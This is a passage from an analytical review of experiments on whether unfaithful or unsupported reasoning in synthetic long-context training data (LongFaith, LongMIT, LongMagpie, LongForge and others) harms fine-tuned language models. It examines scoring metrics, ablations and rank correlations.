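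The same effect inflates LongFaith's lead. LongFaith's prompt requires the teacher to end every chain with "The answer is" and the correct answer, so the student practised that ending in every example. On MultiFieldQA, LongFaith raised F1 from 7.0 to 47.0, while SubEM went from 32.7 to 32.0. On MuSiQue, F1 more than doubled and SubEM fell slightly. Some of the F1 gain may come from better reasoning, because SubEM also gives credit for names mentioned in passing and so can miss an improvement in committing to the right one. But a large part of the gain probably comes from learning to end with a short, clearly stated answer.

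Format does not explain every low F1 score. The chains in MuSiQue-Attribute also end with the phrase, and the student trained on them has an F1 of 13.9, not far below its SubEM of 19.2. Most of its responses do not contain the right answer.

### Response length almost reproduces the ranking

SubEM avoids the problem with the phrase but favors long responses. Ranking the seven students by average response length on MuSiQue gives nearly the same order as ranking them by SubEM. MuSiQue-Attribute is lowest on both, followed by LongMIT, and LongFaith and SeaLong are at the top. Only the three students in the middle change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement:

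ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of students and d is the difference between a student's two ranks. Two students tie at 48.4, so each gets rank 3.5. The squared differences then sum to 3.5, so ρ = 1 − 21/336, or about 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.93 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.96 for HotpotQA, 0.86 for Qasper and 0.68 for MultiFieldQA.

These figures are rough because they come from only seven students, and they have two different explanations. One is that longer responses have more chances to contain the reference string. This matters most for 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, where some reference answers are "yes" or "no". If the check is a plain substring match, a reference of "no" also matches "known" and "north".

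The other explanation is that written reasoning helps a model find the answer, so a student that has learned to reply briefly gets more questions wrong. SubEM gives full marks to a correct two-word answer. The tersest students therefore score low because their replies lack the correct answer, whether or not the wordiest students' high scores are inflated.

Results from Li and colleagues, who built MuSiQue-Attribute, indicate that a model can lose accuracy merely by skipping written reasoning. They prompted ChatGPT, without training it, to answer MuSiQue questions with or without reasoning. Exact match was 15.8 when it gave only the answer and 36.2 when it reasoned first. The gap was nine points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and about six on HotpotQA. Claude-instant, an older Anthropic model, scored the same on MuSiQue either way, although it gained six points when it reasoned with citations. The SubEM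 losses of LongAlpaca, LongAlign and LongReward-SFT are also concentrated on MuSiQue, where ChatGPT's gap was largest.

LongMIT may have directly encouraged short replies. In the LongMIT paper, Chen and colleagues' prompt for single-document questions tells the teacher to answer "directly" when the question concerns numbers, times, people or places, as most MuSiQue questions do. But a later prompt, for merging questions, asks for a reasoning process, and the training responses average 825 characters. The student's responses on MuSiQue average 138 characters, so the student did not carry over whatever reasoning the training set contained.

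Yang and colleagues use response length to explain why SeaLong sometimes beats LongFaith on SubEM. They argue that the SeaLong student explores redundantly and mentions the right answer without settling on it, as in the Narutowicz example. This criticism is fair, but it applies more strongly to LongFaith's own lead over the other sets. Across the five tests, SeaLong's responses are only about 11% longer than LongFaith's, while LongFaith's are 69% longer than LongAlign's.

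### The case of MuSiQue-Attribute

The MuSiQue-Attribute result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about faithfulness, because the dataset's builders had already filtered out wrong answers, false citations and invented quotations.

When Li and colleagues had a computer science graduate check 100 of the chains, 19 still had faulty reasoning despite the correct answer. Fifteen of the 19 were missing a step, and only two contained an invalid step. The fault rate rose with difficulty, from about 12% of two-hop chains to 39% of three-hop and 50% of four-hop chains, although the sample had few three-hop and four-hop chains. Missing steps could teach a student model to skip steps. Invented claims, which LongFaith was designed to remove, were rare.

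The length of the student's responses suggests that it did skip steps. The three-hop chain about the band's record label, which the paper quotes as an example of reasoning with citations, is about 170 characters long even without quotations. On MuSiQue, where every question needs at least two hops, this student's responses averaged 100 characters, so many were probably too short to hold a complete chain.

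Yet the same cited chains had earlier produced a much better student, when Li and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker instruct model, to write them. Even without their extra training tasks and data augmentation, exact match rose from 0 to 29.1 on MuSiQue, from 28.4 to 38.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 33.1 to 49.0 on HotpotQA. Both teams used 500-question test samples from the same earlier paper. F1 is never lower than exact match, so the Vicuna student's F1 on MuSiQue was at least 29.1, more than twice the Llama student's 13.9.

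Part of Vicuna's gain surely came from learning the format, because its score of 0 shows that it couldn't cope with the task. In one example it replied, "The answer is a question." Li and colleagues also found this simple version of the training not robust enough, and their full recipe reached 38.1. Even so, a stronger model trained on the same chains should not end up with half the score because of their content. Something else in the second experiment must have contributed, such as the prompt, the training settings or the lack of other data.

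### Characters, not tokens

The LongFaith paper describes its training inputs as roughly 10,000 tokens long. Like its LongBench lengths, this figure is almost certainly a count of characters, as three comparisons indicate:

- For LongFaith, Yang and colleagues give an average input length of 11,542, while Yuan and colleagues count 2,738 tokens. The ratio is 4.2, a normal number of characters per token in English.
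- For MuSiQue-Attribute, they give 11,395, while its builders report an average of 1,809 words. That is 6.3 per word, which fits characters with spaces and punctuation but is far too high for tokens.
- For LongMIT, they give 280,809. Its builders report 5.07 billion tokens in 64,400 examples, or about 79,000 tokens each.

LongFaith's training inputs are therefore about 2,700 tokens long. The student did generalize to longer inputs, since the longest LongBench task averages about 16,600 tokens at the same ratio, but all these lengths are roughly a quarter of those stated.

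After the correction, at 4.2 characters per token, prompts in the main tests average about 2,600 tokens for MuSiQue, 1,500 for HotpotQA and 1,000 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. The largest reported drops in "long-context" reasoning therefore occurred on fairly short texts, of a size that current models routinely handle. LongFaith's training examples are almost exactly as long as the MuSiQue test prompts, while LongReward-SFT's average about 23,000 tokens by Yuan and colleagues' count.

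The training software may also have shortened the LongMIT examples to fit in memory. Bai and colleagues trained models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on LongAlign using eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, moved part of the work to ordinary memory, and cut off anything beyond 64,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues had four 40-gigabyte GPUs. LoRA saves memory, but very long inputs still need a lot of it, and the published settings do not list a maximum length. If the software did shorten the examples, the student may have learned to produce answers whose evidence was no longer in the input. Even perfectly grounded examples would become unfaithful that way. This is speculation, but the training logs could show whether the examples were shortened.

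### Why other papers report gains from the same data

The papers that introduced LongAlign, LongReward and LongMIT all report good results for their own data. They ran rather different experiments.

| Paper | Starting model | Training data | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongAlign | ChatGLM3-6B, pretrained | Up to 10,000 long examples plus general chat | GPT-4 |
| LongReward | Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, pretrained | 10,000 long examples plus 76,000 general ones | GPT-4o |
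| LongMIT | Llama-3-8B and two InternLM2 models | 64,400 long examples | GPT-4o |
| LongFaith | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Up to 2,000 long examples | String matching |

The LongAlign experiment has the most informative baseline. Bai and colleagues trained one student model only on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and then added 5,000 or 10,000 LongAlign examples. On LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 realistic requests about long documents, the score rose from 3.73 to 5.97 and then 6.21 out of 10. Scores on multi-document questions rose from 41.1 to 42.1 and then 44.4, and performance on short tasks barely changed. GPT-4 rated the responses because chat-tuned models write longer replies than F1 can fairly score. Adding more examples helped even though nobody had verified their answers. However, the student without long data also trained with a different batching method,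 so the comparison is not perfectly clean.

Zhang and colleagues compared their LongReward-SFT students with the official instruct versions of the same models. The Llama student averaged 55.0 on long-document tasks, against 49.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that got worse in the LongFaith experiment. The GLM-4-9B student scored 56.6, below its official counterpart's 60.3. Both students were also clearly weaker at following short instructions, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the general chat data. When they used GPT-4o mini to check the Llama student's responses against the documents, they found support for about 92% of the facts, so training on unfiltered answers had evidently not made this student fabricate regularly.

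In the LongMIT paper, Chen and colleagues report that a Llama model trained on their dataset averaged 64.3 on eight LongBench tasks. The next best model, trained on LongAlign, averaged 52.9, but LongMIT has about 30 times as many tokens as LongAlign. This comparison leaves out the starting models, so it doesn't show whether training made them worse. A second experiment tested an InternLM model before and after training on LongMIT, using RULER, a suite of artificial long-context tasks. The average barely changed for inputs up to 16,000 tokens and rose from 47.6 to 70.3 at 128,000. However, the score on common-word extraction, where the model must pick out the most frequent words in a long list, fell from 67.1 to 40.4 at 8,000 tokens. Training on LongMIT therefore made that model worse at counting words, which has little to do with unsupported reasoning.

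Much of the conflict comes from the starting models. A pretrained model hasn't learned to follow requests, so even mediocre examples teach it something useful. An instruct model already follows requests well, and training on examples in a different style can overwrite that behavior. Li and colleagues observed this without long documents. When they trained Vicuna on Alpaca, a set of short exchanges written by an early OpenAI model, its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench fell from 6.07 to 4.85 out of 10. A version also trained on the multi-hop chains scored 4.98. They attribute the drop to Alpaca being lower in quality than Vicuna's original training conversations. Mixing in general examples is meant to prevent such losses, but it helps only if those examples are at least as good as the model's earlier training data.

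The scoring accounts for much of the rest. Yuan and colleagues retested several of these sets with 2,000 examples each and LoRA settings close to those of the LongFaith experiment, but they started from pretrained models and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer was correct. On LongBench's version of MuSiQue, the Llama student trained on LongReward-SFT got 38.5% right, compared with 33.0% for the official instruct model. In the LongFaith experiment, the LongReward-SFT student had an F1 of 1.1 on the same task. LongFaith still did best of the older sets with 56.5%, so its advantage on this kind of question does not depend on the phrase "The answer is", but its lead over LongReward-SFT shrank from 49 points of F1 to 18 points of accuracy.

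That advantage did not extend to less familiar questions. On LooGLE, a benchmark that includes calculation and putting events in order, the LongFaith student scored lowest among the retested Llama students, with 36.0 against 38.8 for LongReward-SFT and 39.3 for LongAlign. The LongFaith student built on Qwen2.5-7B also came last in its group. These results suggest that much of LongFaith's large lead on MuSiQue comes from training on MuSiQue questions. Averaged over three benchmarks, none of the students trained on the older sets matched the official instruct models, but this is not evidence of harm, since the students had never been through the official training.

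## What happens when only the faithfulness of the data changes?

Yang and colleagues also ran a narrower experiment that avoids most of the other differences between training sets. They kept the questions, the student and the teacher the same, and changed only what they showed the teacher before it wrote its reasoning chains. Students trained on less faithful chains generally improved less. No student scored below the starting model on any of the three tests, but the one trained on the least faithful chains gained almost nothing on the hardest test.

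### Four versions of the same examples

The starting model was again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote chains for about 2,000 questions from MuSiQue. T(…) is the chain the teacher writes from the material in brackets. Q is the question, D is the full set of 20 documents, F is the supporting passages among them, and A is the human-verified answer. The instruction is either to reason step by step with citations ("cite") or just to reason step by step ("reason").

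full = T(cite, Q, F, A)

no citations = T(reason, Q, F, A)

no ground truth = T(cite, Q, D)

no documents = T(reason, Q, A)

Each of the four Alanje chains illustrates one of these versions. The good chain belongs to the full version, and the chain without citation numbers belongs to the second. The chain ending in 1903 comes from a teacher without ground truth, and the Loughborough chain comes from a teacher without documents.

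The student always trains with the question and all 20 documents as input and the teacher's chain as output. In the no-documents version, the student therefore learns to produce a chain that the teacher wrote without seeing those documents.

Two of the names are a little misleading because each version removes more than its name suggests. The no-ground-truth version withholds both the answer and the selection of supporting passages, so the teacher has to find the relevant documents among 20. The no-documents version removes the instruction to cite as well as the passages, so it is most fairly compared with the no-citations version, whose teacher prompt differs only in containing the passages.

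### The scores

These are the exact-match scores, with 500 questions per test:

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 39.2 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| Full | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| No citations | 40.2 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| No ground truth | 30.4 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 47.6 |
| No documents | 20.0 | 55.8 | 47.4 | 41.1 |

A score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.2 points for a score near 50% on 500 questions. The difference between two students' scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a gap of less than six points on a single test is weak evidence that the students differ. For the averages, which cover 1,500 questions, the threshold is about 3.6 points. These thresholds are somewhat too strict because all the students answered the same questions, so a question-by-question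 comparison could detect smaller gaps.

Citations made no clear difference. The full version beat the no-citations version on all three tests, but by at most 3.6 points.

Removing the ground truth lowered the student's score on MuSiQue by ten points, which is well beyond sampling error. On the other two tests, the student scored slightly higher without it, but the differences were too small to be meaningful.

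Removing the documents had the largest effect, halving the MuSiQue score from 40.2 in the no-citations version to 20.0. In both cases the teacher had the correct answer and an instruction to end with it, so the difference almost certainly comes from the steps before the answer. This is the experiment's best evidence that unfaithful reasoning does harm.

It also shows that filtering by final answer alone can favor worse training data. Nearly all the chains written without documents would pass such a filter, while many of those written without ground truth would not. Yet the student trained on the chains written without documents did worse, by ten points on MuSiQue and 6.5 points on average.

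The Alanje examples suggest a reason. The 1903 chain at least uses the documents, and its answer follows from its last step, although that step is invented. The answer in the Loughborough chain does not follow from anything, and a student model that learns to reason this way has no answer to copy at test time.

### Did the no-documents student really stay level?

The no-documents student scored one point above the starting model on MuSiQue, but exact match favors every trained student over the starting model, because all four versions of the data train students to end with "The answer is". The starting model's SubEM was 64.2, but Yang and colleagues do not report SubEM for the four versions.

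Another experiment indicates what the starting model can do when the format is less of an obstacle. In *Chain-of-Thought Matters*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the same instruct model on a lengthened version of MuSiQue and measured an F1 of 45.3, compared with 25.8 in the LongFaith experiment. The student trained on the full version had an exact match of 40.6 and an F1 of 54.0, and at that ratio of exact match to F1, an F1 of 45.3 corresponds to an exact match of about 34. The estimate is rough because the prompts and test inputs differ, but it suggests that the no-documents student lost real ability and made up for it by learning the format.

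The no-documents student also did worse than the starting model on the harder MuSiQue questions, which take three or four hops. It answered 40 of 246 correctly, compared with 54 for the starting model. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

### Comparison questions reverse the order

On 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, the totals hide two opposite effects. Here are the same scores by type of question:

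| Training data | 2Wiki, two-hop (395) | 2Wiki, four-hop (105) | HotpotQA, bridge (412) | HotpotQA, comparison (88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.4 | 68.6 | 28.6 | 38.6 |
| Full | 51.1 | 71.4 | 57.0 | 37.5 |
| No citations | 48.9 | 62.9 | 56.6 | 30.7 |
| No ground truth | 49.6 | 79.0 | 54.9 | 64.8 |
| No documents | 47.1 | 88.6 | 45.9 | 54.5 |

The full version is best on two-hop and bridge questions, and the no-documents version is worst. On four-hop and comparison questions, the less faithful versions do much better. For example, the no-documents student answered 18 more four-hop questions correctly than the full student, but 16 fewer two-hop questions. Overall, it answered two more of the 500 questions correctly, which looks like a tie.

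Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the form of MuSiQue's answers. These are specific things such as names and dates, so a student trained on them tends to answer with one even when the question calls for "yes" or "no", as in the "India" example. The researchers think the students trained without ground truth or without documents explored more, which helped on these questions but led to hallucinations elsewhere.

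This explanation works for the version without ground truth, where the teacher chose its own final answers, but less well for the no-documents version. The no-documents teacher received the same MuSiQue answers as the full version's teacher, so its student practised the same kind of ending, yet that student still scored 88.6 on the four-hop questions. Perhaps a student that has learned to reason from memory does well when it only has to decide whether two directors share a nationality. The paper doesn't report response lengths or error counts for these students, which would settle this.

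Either way, these yes-or-no questions are a weak test of grounded reasoning, because guessing is right about half the time. But the results show that a training set with faithful reasoning can still teach a bad habit if all its answers have the same form.

### What the loss of ground truth leaves open

The ten-point loss on MuSiQue from removing the ground truth is harder to interpret than the loss from removing the documents. Without the human answer, the teacher makes more mistakes in its chains, but it also words its final answers differently. MuSiQue's annotators had their own habits, such as how precise a place or date should be, and a student that copies them scores higher on exact match. The student can't learn these habits from a teacher that wasn't given the answers. This would explain why the loss appears on MuSiQue and not on two-hop or bridge questions from other sources, where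 the full version leads by only about two points. However, MuSiQue is also the hardest of the three tests, so errors in the training chains could matter more there.

Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the chains written without ground truth reach a wrong answer, but probably more than half do. ChatGPT got 58% of its MuSiQue questions wrong when it wrote the chains for MuSiQue-Attribute, and here the teacher was a small model and half the questions needed four hops. If that estimate is right, a student trained mostly on wrong answers still gained eleven points on MuSiQue and about as much as the full student on the other tests. This makes it hard to argue that incorrect chains are harmful in themselves.

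As in the main experiment, Yang and colleagues did only one training run per version. They built the same four versions with three other teachers but published this comparison only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The choice of teacher matters. Students trained on the full version scored between 35.4 and 44.8 on MuSiQue depending on the teacher, a range almost as large as the effect of removing the ground truth.

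### Varying the reasoning behind correct answers

Researchers can separate faithfulness from the human answers by keeping only chains with correct answers and then selecting among them. Zhu and colleagues did this with pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After a brief warm-up on 300 examples, each model wrote 30 chains for each of 3,000 MuSiQue questions, quoting the excerpts it relied on. The researchers discarded every chain whose final answer differed from the human one, which left about 2,000 questions with at least one usable chain.

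They then added two checks. The first is a string match that requires each quoted excerpt to appear word for word in the documents. In the second, a judge model that does not see the documents rates each chain for coherence, concision and reliance on retrieved information instead of memory. The researchers keep the highest-rated chain for each question.

| Training data | Llama, MuSiQue | Llama, average | Qwen, MuSiQue | Qwen, average |
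|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no chains | 47.0 | 34.7 | 49.2 | 37.1 |
| Chains with correct answers | 54.0 | 40.9 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| Quotations also exact | 54.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 |
| Best-rated chain as well | 60.6 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 45.2 |

Adding any chain with a correct answer raised the seven-task averages by six or seven points, while requiring exact quotations added only 0.5 and 1.1 points. The researchers reported the better of two training epochs for each student model, so the smaller gains could easily be noise.

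Grounding may still matter despite the small gain. The check confirms that a quotation exists but does not test whether the next step follows from it, so a chain with an invented conclusion can pass. Zhu and colleagues also do not report how many chains failed. If few did, the two training sets were nearly the same.

The judge's rating raised Llama's score on MuSiQue by 5.8 points and Qwen's by 2.1. Only part of that rating concerns faithfulness, so a preference for shorter or more orderly chains might have produced the same improvement.

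*Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), which uses questions about industrial equipment, tests a much cruder fault. The researchers deliberately paired the teacher's reasoning with incorrect final answers that did not match it, and student performance fell by between 13.3% and 21.4%. The tasks did not involve long documents, and the wrong answers alone could have caused the drop. But the result fits the LongFaith pattern, in which the worst training data also had answers that did not follow from the reasoning.

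### LongCrafter's ablations

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of their own method, LongCrafter, to measure what each contributes. The method has three stages, all carried out by the model GLM-5:

1. It matches documents to one of 32 types of task, such as reconstructing a timeline, and retrieves related documents where the task needs several.
2. It extracts possible evidence from every part of the text, then selects the smallest set that supports a single answer. It links these passages by relations such as cause or order in time, which produces an evidence graph.
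3. It writes a question that requires the evidence in the graph, and a response that quotes its evidence word for word at each step.

A final check discards questions that are ambiguous, unanswerable or open to more than one answer. The researchers then trained pretrained models on 2,000 examples and averaged their accuracy over LongBench, LooGLE and LongBench v2, a set of 503 difficult multiple-choice questions. With the complete method, the averages were 45.15 for Qwen2.5-7B and 45.71 for Llama-3.1-8B. The changes below are in points:

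| Change to the training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No citations | −5.25 | −4.08 |
| No evidence graph | −12.64 | −11.89 |
| Only tasks with local evidence | −8.29 | −6.80 |
| Only tasks with scattered evidence | −7.24 | −5.15 |
| Only common types of task | −7.72 | −6.78 |

Removing the evidence graph lowered scores the most, by twelve points, but it also made tasks with scattered evidence easier. Their average difficulty fell from 2.59 to 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers inspected 100 of the new examples and found about 30% clearly poor. That figure includes overly easy questions, unfaithful answers and flawed logic, so the share of unfaithful answers is unknown. Training only on tasks with local evidence lowered scores by seven or eight points, which suggests that easier questions could account for much of the twelve-point loss.

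The citation ablation is closer to a test of faithfulness because it targets only the responses. But each reasoning step in LongCrafter is built around a quotation, so removing the citations may also have removed some of the written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues do not describe the replacement responses.

Part of the loss also comes from LongBench v2, where the students trained without citations scored 22.4 and 21.8, below the score of about 25 expected from guessing among four options. Some of their errors may therefore have been failures to choose any option. Leaving out this test reduces the losses to 4.5 and 3.4 points.

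Those losses are still larger than the 1.9-point gain from citations in the LongFaith experiment. Copying a passage may teach more than writing a document number, because the student has to find the exact words. But *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that a model trained on the SynSciQA++ dataset answered less correctly than one trained on the same data with the citations removed. The suggested explanation is that the markers disrupt patterns of writing learned in pretraining.

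Citation ablations mainly measure how much it helps to show where the evidence is, and they reveal little about the harm from invented evidence.

### Editing only the unsupported statements

The most direct experiment would be to correct only the unsupported statements in a set of responses, then train one student model on the original set and another on the corrected set. Researchers in summarization and dialogue have come closest to this, partly because they encountered unfaithful training data years before long-context models were common.

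*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined a dataset that used the introductory sentence of each BBC article as its reference summary. Many of these summaries contained information missing from the rest of the article. The study attributed models' hallucinations partly to this data and partly to shortcomings in the models. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022) found that dialogue models produced even more hallucinations than their training conversations contained.

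For *FaithDial* (2022), annotators rewrote the hallucinated replies in an existing set of conversations to agree with the supplied Wikipedia text. Models trained on the edited conversations were significantly more faithful. This is strong evidence that unsupported statements in training data carry over into a model's responses, though it doesn't concern multi-step reasoning.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, applied the same idea to a large language model. Two medical experts read 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients and marked 286 statements that the hospital notes did not support. Most were probably not mistakes, since a doctor may know things that are missing from the notes. The researchers removed or replaced these statements, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original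 summaries and another on the cleaned ones. The experts checked both models' summaries for 20 new patients without knowing which model had written which.

| Per summary | Trained on originals | Trained on cleaned summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements in the training data | 2.86 | 0 |
| Unsupported statements by the student | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| Key facts the student omitted | 3.77 | 3.73 |

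The student trained on the originals made unsupported statements at almost the same rate as the doctors. Training on the cleaned data reduced that rate by only 40%, even though the experts had found nothing left to remove from it. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 20 patients. The reduction of 1.05 statements is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of summaries as independent.

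Omissions barely changed. In this experiment, training on unsupported data seems to have made the student's statements less reliable, but the student was apparently no worse at finding the important facts. If the same holds for reasoning over long documents, much of the harm could be missing from answer scores.

### How much unsupported text is in the data?

These experiments mostly compare two extremes, but a typical synthetic training set lies between them. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four small models summarize news articles and conversations, and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized one news collection, 17% of its summaries contained an unsupported passage, and such passages made up about 8% of the tokens in those summaries. When a one-billion-parameter model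 summarized conversations, the figures were 83% and 43%. The unsupported share of all training tokens could therefore range from roughly 1% to 35%, depending on the teacher and the task.

LongFaith's no-documents version is much more extreme, because its teacher wrote every step from the question, the answer and its own memory. The halved MuSiQue score shows what happens when hardly any of the reasoning draws on the documents, but not how much harm a few invented steps would do in an otherwise grounded training set. Huang and colleagues don't measure this either, because their baseline student trained only on summaries without marked errors.

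They do describe an earlier method that comes close to isolating the effect. Goyal and Durrett (2021) identified unsupported facts in training summaries and excluded the tokens expressing them from the loss, without changing the summaries themselves. This improved the model's faithfulness.

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to vary the share of ungrounded examples without changing the questions, reasoning or answers. For a fraction P of the training questions, the student receives the documents that support the answer, along with some distractors. For the rest, it receives only distractors, but the target response still quotes a supporting document, which the student cannot see. Lowering P therefore increases the share of ungrounded examples.

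The researchers include such examples on purpose, to make the student memorize facts about its target field. Their student, based on Llama 2 7B, scored 35.3 on HotpotQA, while one trained on questions and answers without documents scored 4.4 when given documents at test time. A training set can therefore contain deliberately ungrounded examples and still produce a large gain, although much of this gain came from learning to write out the reasoning.

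However, RAFT's tests come from the same field as its training data, where memorized facts are useful. These tests could therefore hide the harm of a student answering from memory when it should read the documents. Measuring that harm would require test documents with facts that the student has never encountered or that contradict what it has memorized.

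## Do training sets with fewer unsupported steps produce better models?

Existing long-context training sets with fewer unsupported steps do not tend to produce better models. For LongForge, Chen and colleagues measured how many steps lack support in seven public sets, then trained student models on each set. The set that ranked second to last for correctness produced the best students. The sets differ in many other ways, so unsupported steps may still do harm, but not enough to determine how the students ranked.

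### Unsupported steps in seven public sets

Chen and colleagues ran LongForge's analyzer on 1,000 examples from each of the sets described at the start except MuSiQue-Attribute, seven in all. Correctness, the share of an answer's steps that are supported, averaged 0.786. LongAlign had the highest average, 0.905, and LongAlpaca had the lowest, 0.572, slightly below LongMagpie's. More than half the steps lacked support in 29% of LongMagpie's examples and 39% of LongAlpaca's.

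The order does not match how carefully developers checked the data. Nobody verified LongAlign's answers, yet they had higher correctness than LongFaith's, whose teacher model had the correct answer and the supporting passages. However, LongFaith's answers contain more reasoning. Only 27% go from evidence to conclusion in a single step, compared with 48% of LongAlign's, and across the seven sets deeper reasoning tends to have lower correctness.

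The rank correlation between depth and correctness is −0.25, partly because answers with more steps have more chances to fail. If every step had a 20% chance of failing, a one-step answer would have perfect correctness 80% of the time and a six-step answer 26% of the time. But the failure rate per step also seems to rise slightly with length. Of all the steps in the seven sets, 23.3% are unsupported, while the average share per example is 21.4%. The first figure is higher because it gives more weight to answers with many steps.

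Failed steps vary in severity. In one LongMagpie answer that Chen and colleagues examine, the teacher paraphrased a comparison from the document, changed one side of it, and drew a conclusion that the document does not support. That teacher misread a real passage, while the one that produced the Loughborough chain had no passages to read. Correctness counts both faults equally. It also excludes isolated assertions, which have no basis in the document, so the ranking might change if they were included.

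### Retraining on each set

Chen and colleagues started with pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, so the models learned to follow requests only from the data under test. For each set, they trained on 2,048 examples for two epochs, updating all the weights. They repeated this with three random seeds, drawing a new sample each time, which gives an estimate of noise that the LongFaith experiment lacks.

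They averaged the scores over six benchmarks. Four have come up already: LongBench, LongBench v2, LooGLE and RULER. In the fifth, MRCR, the model must find one particular reply in a long conversation that contains several similar ones. The sixth is HELMET, from which they used tasks in question answering, re-ranking passages and learning from examples in the prompt.

The table also gives each set's average breadth (evidence spans) and depth (steps on the longest path). Lengths are in Llama tokens.

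| Training set | Breadth | Depth | Input length | Answer length | Llama score | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongAlign | 6.3 | 1.6 | 16,773 | 201 | 41.3 | 50.3 |
| LongAlpaca | 11.2 | 2.0 | 12,144 | 265 | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| LongReward-SFT | 12.4 | 1.6 | 23,214 | 341 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| LongMIT | 6.4 | 1.6 | 77,957 | 174 | 44.3 | 51.8 |
| SeaLong | 4.1 | 1.8 | 18,212 | 253 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
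| LongMagpie | 6.5 | 1.9 | 5,322 | 729 | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| LongFaith | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2,508 | 218 | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| LongForge-1 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 18,268 | 535 | 48.9 | 56.9 |
| LongForge-N | 95.5 | 4.4 | 20,518 | 3,508 | 50.6 | 57.9 |

LongMagpie is the best of the older sets on both models. It leads LongMIT by less than two standard errors on Llama and LongReward-SFT by about six on Qwen.

Two of LongForge's researchers, Xing Wu and Songlin Hu, also worked on LongMagpie. Gao and colleagues had already reported leading results for LongMagpie on HELMET, RULER and LongBench v2, three of the six benchmarks here. However, LongMagpie also comes first on the average of the other three, though only narrowly on Llama, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain its lead. The length of its answers might explain it. They are at least twice as long as those in any other older set, so each example gives the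 student more text to learn from.

Comparing the sets with the highest and lowest correctness gives no consistent answer. Llama scored 0.9 points higher when fine-tuned on LongAlign than on LongAlpaca, but Qwen scored 1.2 points lower.

### The rank correlation

The Spearman correlation (ρ), used earlier for response length, is between −0.46 and 0.18 for correctness and the Llama students' average score. LongAlign, LongMagpie and LongAlpaca rank first, sixth and seventh for correctness, and fourth, first and fifth for average score. Their squared rank differences add up to 38, and the other four sets add between 8 and 44, depending on their order.

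For the Qwen students, ρ lies between −0.68 and −0.04. It would be close to 1 if cleaner training sets reliably produced better students. With only seven sets, ρ has to reach about ±0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these negative values do not show that unsupported steps help either.

SeaLong and LongFaith scored lowest on both models, and both consist entirely of MuSiQue questions with worked answers. Correctness still shows no benefit when these two sets are excluded. For the remaining five, ρ is between 0 and 0.1 on Llama and between −0.4 and −0.3 on Qwen.

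Breadth predicts scores better, with correlations of 0.57 on Llama and 0.79 on Qwen. But these correlations also depend on the two MuSiQue-based sets, which have the narrowest answers and the lowest scores. Without those sets, the correlations for breadth fall to −0.1 and 0.5. Depth correlates negatively with scores, at −0.43 on Llama and −0.36 on Qwen.

Such a comparison could also miss an effect of unsupported steps, because the harm may begin only above a certain level. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers to solve arithmetic expressions step by step from data containing errors. Below a critical noise level, the models learned to follow the rules of arithmetic through each step, but at higher levels they came to skip steps.

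If long-context training has a similar threshold, and all seven sets are below it, their differences in correctness would hardly matter. That would fit the LongFaith experiment, where the score on MuSiQue halved only when the teacher had no documents. The analogy is loose, though, because those transformers had learned nothing except arithmetic from noisy examples, while the students here started with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining.

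### Why LongFaith came second to last

LongFaith has the most explicit safeguards for faithfulness of the seven sets, but the experiment put it at a disadvantage in several ways. Its poor result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that training sets with fewer unsupported steps produce better models.

Chen and colleagues converted all the sets to one format, with the document and question as input, the answer as output, and no other instructions. This removed LongFaith's instruction to reason with citations, which Yang and colleagues treat as integral to their method. A student trained this way learns to answer any question with a cited reasoning chain, including one that needs only a word or a number.

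LongFaith's inputs are also the shortest, at about 2,500 tokens, while some tests run to 128,000. This may be why its students had the lowest RULER scores on both models. But short inputs are not necessarily a serious handicap, since LongMagpie's are the next shortest.

The scoring of LongBench probably matters more. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) score the English question-answering tasks in *LongBench* with F1 and caution that this metric can underrate models that write longer responses. Chen and colleagues do not name the metric they used, but their results look very much like F1 applied to whole responses.

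Suppose the reference answer is "Gabriel Narutowicz" and a student gives the right answer at the end of a 100-word chain. Precision is 2/100 and recall is 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 0.04

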